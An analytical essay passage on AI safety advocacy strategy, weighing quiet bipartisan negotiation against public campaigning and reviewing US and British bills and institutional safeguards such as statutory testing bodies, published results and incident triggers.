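In *Seductive Salience*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht expects voters to become sure that AI matters without becoming clear about what it does. If AI speeds up drug discovery or raises productivity, the benefits will be spread thinly and few people will credit AI for them, whereas layoffs are easy to notice. The worst dangers are also hard to see. An engineered pathogen, for example, does no visible harm until someone releases it.

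Politicians will then attach AI to the issues they already campaign on. Leicht's examples include Senator Bernie Sanders, a longtime critic of corporate power who now wants to pause AI development, and Senator Josh Hawley, a critic of large technology companies who now attacks AI labs. Support for AI rules will come to depend on how voters feel about jobs, prices or technology companies, and only loosely on how dangerous the models are. If the economy improved, support might fade just as the models became more dangerous.

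Support of this kind is good for blocking policies. The people who defeated the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws ranged from musicians to people who fear human extinction, and they only had to agree that they disliked it. Writing a rule would require them to agree on much more. Leicht also thinks that a clumsy rule for frontier AI can do more harm than no rule, for example by prompting companies to keep their strongest models for internal use, where the public has less influence over them. He therefore wants politicians, companies and safety groups to settle such rules early, while few voters are paying attention. He would save public pressure for policies that cannot pass without it, such as large-scale redistribution after job losses.

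In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht describes a bargain that such talks could produce. Congress would override some state AI laws and, in exchange, pass narrow but strong federal rules for frontier AI. The negotiators would start in private, because a safety group that openly bargained with the industry would anger its allies even if the deal failed.

Another argument for keeping quiet is that, in the worst case, one party would come to oppose all safety measures on principle, and no protection would last because that party would eventually govern. American gun policy went some way in this direction. In 1977, members who wanted the National Rifle Association to focus on gun rights took over its leadership, and over the following decades the parties and the states moved far apart on guns. But both parties' voters still support some limits, such as keeping guns from people under domestic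 violence restraining orders, so a party split on AI might also leave a few measures intact. Advocates who worry about the worst case want experts from both sides to agree on the facts before politicians take positions.

### Passing laws that few people notice

Leicht's plan works only if politicians can pass laws without much public attention. Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias called this "Secret Congress" in the newsletter Slow Boring in 2021. They observed that Congress was deadlocked over guns and the minimum wage but had recently passed major bipartisan laws on schools, money laundering and clean energy research with little publicity.

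Bazelon and Yglesias attribute the difference to who gets the credit. When a famous bill passes with votes from both parties, voters think better of the president, so the other party has a reason to block it. Hardly anyone counts an obscure bill as a win for the president, and members can vote for it without angering their primary voters. The article also cites the political scientist Frances Lee, who found that the parties in Congress move further apart on an issue when the president champions it.

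Partisan conflict may partly cause press coverage rather than result from it, because journalists write about conflict and tend to ignore bills that both parties already like. Some prominent laws also pass with support from both parties. A Claremont McKenna College blog quotes the journalist David Leonhardt, who lists examples from Biden's presidency, including laws on infrastructure, semiconductor chips and gun violence.

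Leicht himself doubted in early 2025 that safety rules would get through Secret Congress. He argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that the method works only for policies without serious drawbacks, because one party can always gain politically by drawing public attention to a policy that has them. Safety rules seemed to have such drawbacks because they might slow growth or help China. Republicans also associated them with Biden, while Democrats did not care enough to campaign for them.

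By that standard, Secret Congress could probably produce a small testing centre but not a power to block models. The House committee's unanimous vote on the American centre fits this, though the full House had not voted on the bill by mid-September. Even an unopposed bill has to compete for time with bills that people are actively demanding.

### The argument for publicity

ControlAI, which ran the British campaign for politicians' signatures, wants governments to agree on a worldwide ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI). In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue that officials will accept the economic and military costs of a ban only if they feel pressure from many directions at once, because a single small faction is easy to ignore. They say the main obstacle is ignorance. ControlAI's staff had met lawmakers more than 300 times, and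 in most of those meetings nobody had explained the risk of extinction to the lawmaker before.

ControlAI's *Designing the DIP*, which sets out the reasoning behind the group's campaign plan, also objects to quiet strategies in principle. It argues that if everyone who knows about a danger agrees not to mention it in public, their silence becomes one reason nobody acts. It adds that quiet plans exclude citizens from a decision that could kill them. A campaigner made the same complaint in reply to one of Leicht's essays, writing that who hears about the risk "is not a decision for some small group in SF to make". Leicht answered that he had no objection to people taking up the issue, only to strategists building a movement for them.

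Other advocates care more about the balance of power. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, companies had seven times as many meetings with the European Commission about AI in 2023 as civil society groups did. An advocate who avoids publicity has to compete with companies at lobbying in private, where companies are strongest.

Some people want to use elections to put this pressure on politicians. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports the view that worries about jobs and fairness could draw people to the subject of catastrophic risk. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, urged political leaders to take a strong stand on AI. Public First Action, the network that Chris Stewart and Brad Carson set up, tries to apply electoral pressure without favoring a party. It had raised $80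 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

### Quiet work can turn into neglect

When AI safety gets little attention, politicians can agree on a law more easily, but they can also neglect it. Labour went more than two years without delivering its promised AI bill and suffered almost no political damage. In Washington, officials and companies worked out a model-review framework that the public could not read. A quiet strategy can therefore lead to the retreat by consensus that its supporters want to avoid. They may not notice, because slow negotiations look much like abandoned ones from outside.

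Leicht replies that safety advocates have money, good proposals and access to policymakers, unlike the scrappy charities that fought the tobacco industry. He also warns AI companies that if they refuse every compromise, advocates will turn to populists who would regulate them much more harshly. But companies will fear the populists only if somebody is able and willing to rouse the public, so the quiet negotiation Leicht favors depends on the campaigners he would like to restrain.

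He admits that the democratic objection deeply worries him. He answers that voters elect representatives to work on hard problems and can judge the results at the next presidential election. This fairly describes how most technical law gets made, but it is a less convincing answer if AI companies might build systems that nobody can control before that election, since voters could not then reverse the decision.

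In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act offered roughly the bargain Leicht had proposed, but safety groups attacked it. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes an advertisement against Trahan that ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. The campaign did not mention what the draft would do for frontier safety. He fears that politicians who might have proposed a different compromise will now decide not to.

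The next version of the bill was better. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, had concerns about the draft but is quoted in a press release on Capitol Releases praising the FRONTIER Act's strong audits and narrower override of state laws. Press releases mostly quote supporters, but the bill's text did change. Public criticism from people who have read a bill can evidently improve its drafting. It is unclear whether a mass campaign would have the same effect.

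### Attention can go to the wrong proposal

Leicht's main example of attention going wrong is a bill from Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which he connects with calls to pause AI. Safety advocates had helped interest both politicians in AI. He calls the bill "an ineffective version of an ill-advised idea" and says that even sympathisers defend it only as a way to send a message. The bill could also persuade Republicans that a pause is a socialist policy, although many of Trump's voters favoured one in the Politico poll.

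Leicht acknowledges that people who think catastrophe is very likely may reasonably accept this risk, because they expect ordinary politics to fail. A bill that cannot pass may also make moderate bills look more reasonable. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he accepts that radical protesters have sometimes helped moderates in this way, but only where the public could tell the two groups apart. He doubts that the public could do so in AI safety, where radicals and moderates often rely on the same donors.

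ControlAI's answer is to talk only about extinction. Miotti and colleagues agree with Leicht that a vague dislike of AI can do harm. They see environmentalism as a warning because it became hugely popular and then opposed useful technologies such as nuclear power. They expect the risk of extinction to stay out of party politics because almost nobody in any party wants to die.

The history of climate policy makes that expectation doubtful. Hardly anyone wants floods and droughts either, but American voters still divided over whether the danger was real and what to do about it. Ignorance may not be the main obstacle among voters, since in the spring 2026 poll described earlier, many more American voters thought human extinction from AI likely than put AI among their most important issues. ControlAI could reply that those voters had not heard about the danger often enough, or from people they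 trusted.

Both sides can cite events from September 2026. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that separate negotiations between Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled. The only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one about electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). This is close to what Leicht predicted, since voters were alarmed about AI and Congress turned to electricity costs. But Congress had not passed a frontier safety law in the quieter years either.

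Electoral pressure also had mixed results. Groups on the two sides of the AI debate spent $27 million on Alex Bores's Manhattan primary, according to Fortune (2026). The winner, Micah Lasher, promised to take no cues from either side in protecting "our kids, our jobs, our environment", a list that leaves out catastrophic risk. The advocacy group Encode quotes Carson calling Bores's loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory". He thought the pressure had made OpenAI distance itself from the rival fund. An article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reports that nearly all the candidates backed by either side had won their primaries. That is weak evidence of influence, since both sides may have backed likely winners.

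Leicht reports that congressional leaders responded to the spending by encouraging members to take no position on AI. If so, a very expensive public fight can also lead to a retreat by consensus, because the two groups' spending made silence the safest choice for politicians even though both groups wanted them to take sides.

By December 2026 few American advocates could still hope to keep AI out of the news, but they could draft bills quietly and then argue for them in public, using each approach where it is strongest. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of Trump's veto to favour light regulation (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). In Britain a government with a majority doesn't need secrecy to pass a bill, so advocates there have more to gain from publicity that makes ministers want one.

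### Measures that could help in either case

Nobody can be sure whether the parties will neglect AI safety or fight over it, so it makes sense to look for protections that would work in either case.

| Measure | Weak point it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Statutory footing** | A minister can close or redirect a safety body by announcement | The law is slow to pass and slow to correct |
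| **Published test results** | Testing can stop without anyone noticing | Companies may share less, and some results could help attackers |
| **Sponsors in several parties** | Voters come to see safety as one party's cause | Each sponsor wants concessions |
| **Bills drafted in advance** | Attention arrives and nobody has a workable proposal | Drafts go out of date |
| **Automatic review triggers** | Ministers can ignore a warning | False alarms, or a trigger that misses the real danger |
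| **State or devolved laws** | One national election can remove every rule | Companies face differing rules, and states lack classified information |

The Great American AI Act would have established the American testing centre in law, moved it out of the standards agency NIST and authorised $100 million a year for it, according to LawAI, a legal research group. That is about ten times the centre's 2026 budget. But a legal duty to test depends on the staff who carry it out, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out about a proposal for compulsory tests before release. Under that proposal, the centre could not block a model, and a company could release one if the centre missed its deadline. A government could therefore weaken the rule just by leaving posts unfilled.

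Congress can also build updates into a statute. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department and set 180-day deadlines for three sets of rules, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The under secretary could also exempt companies by raising the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine which developers the law covers, but the summary doesn't mention a power to lower them. If cheaper methods let small companies build dangerous models, Congress might have to amend the act to cover them, which is how policy drift usually starts.

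Publishing test results costs little and would quickly expose a quiet retreat. A safety body could keep its test questions secret and still list which dangers it had tested for and when. ControlAI raises the serious objection that "Detection without enforcement is insufficient", since a company can read a bad result and carry on. *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) suggests giving results some force by having federal agencies buy certain AI systems only if independent auditors have certified them. Where testing is voluntary, a company that expects an embarrassing report may stop providing its models, so publication works best alongside a legal right to access the models.

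**Sponsors from several parties** make it harder for voters to treat safety as the other side's project, and they leave someone to defend a policy after an election. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes a new caucus that could help find them. Leicht wants separate safety organisations and funds for every political camp, so that a hawkish Republican and a left-wing Democrat can each hear the case from someone they trust. He accepts that these groups would sometimes fight each other. They would also bring more private money into politics, which he dislikes but considers unavoidable. Sponsors will be hard to recruit if they expect the kind of advertisement Trahan faced.

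**Bills drafted in advance** would have helped after the Mythos announcement in April 2026, when British ministers faced a capability shock with no bill ready. *The Direct Institutional Plan* says that ControlAI has already drafted bills, including one for Britain. Such drafts need regular revision. Leicht notes that a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, would have been basically unworkable two years later. A parliamentary committee could ask for a revised draft every year, which would also test whether the government still had the expertise to write one.

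An **automatic trigger** goes further by obliging officials to act whether or not they are interested. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers report an incident within 24 hours. A government agency would then contain the damage if necessary, investigate the cause and strengthen defences. An incident trigger would not respond to a jump in capability that had hurt nobody, so a second trigger should depend on test results. A trigger should probably require a public decision by a fixed date but leave the choice of remedy open, since a hurried remedy might be wrong.

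The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. This would save months after a shock, but a secretary could decline to use the power, or use it against a company the president disliked. Carson's other group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a safeguard against each risk. It would forbid the regulator from lowering safety standards below a level already set, and would let courts promptly review any emergency action (ARI, 2026). The first rule could also protect bad standards, because an official who wanted to drop a useless test might have to prove that dropping it did not lower the standard.

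State laws sustained American AI safety policy while the federal government was hostile to it. In early 2025, Leicht advised against seeking such laws because he thought they would tie safety to unpopular regulation. That September, California passed its frontier AI law, which became a model for the federal draft he later supported. State laws also have drawbacks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states disagree about definitions and scope, details that have often held up legislation. All three states with frontier AI laws have Democratic governors, which makes it easier to portray the laws as partisan.

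Congress can override state laws, and the FRONTIER Act would override new ones on outside audits and incident reporting. ARI would accept only a narrow, conditional override. Federal enforcement can stop, as happened with much of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's work, so a useful condition would be that state laws come back into force if the federal office stops enforcing the national one. Britain's devolved governments could do less than US states, because Westminster controls product safety and national security. But Scotland and Wales run their own health services, and could refuse to buy hospital AI systems that had not passed independent tests.
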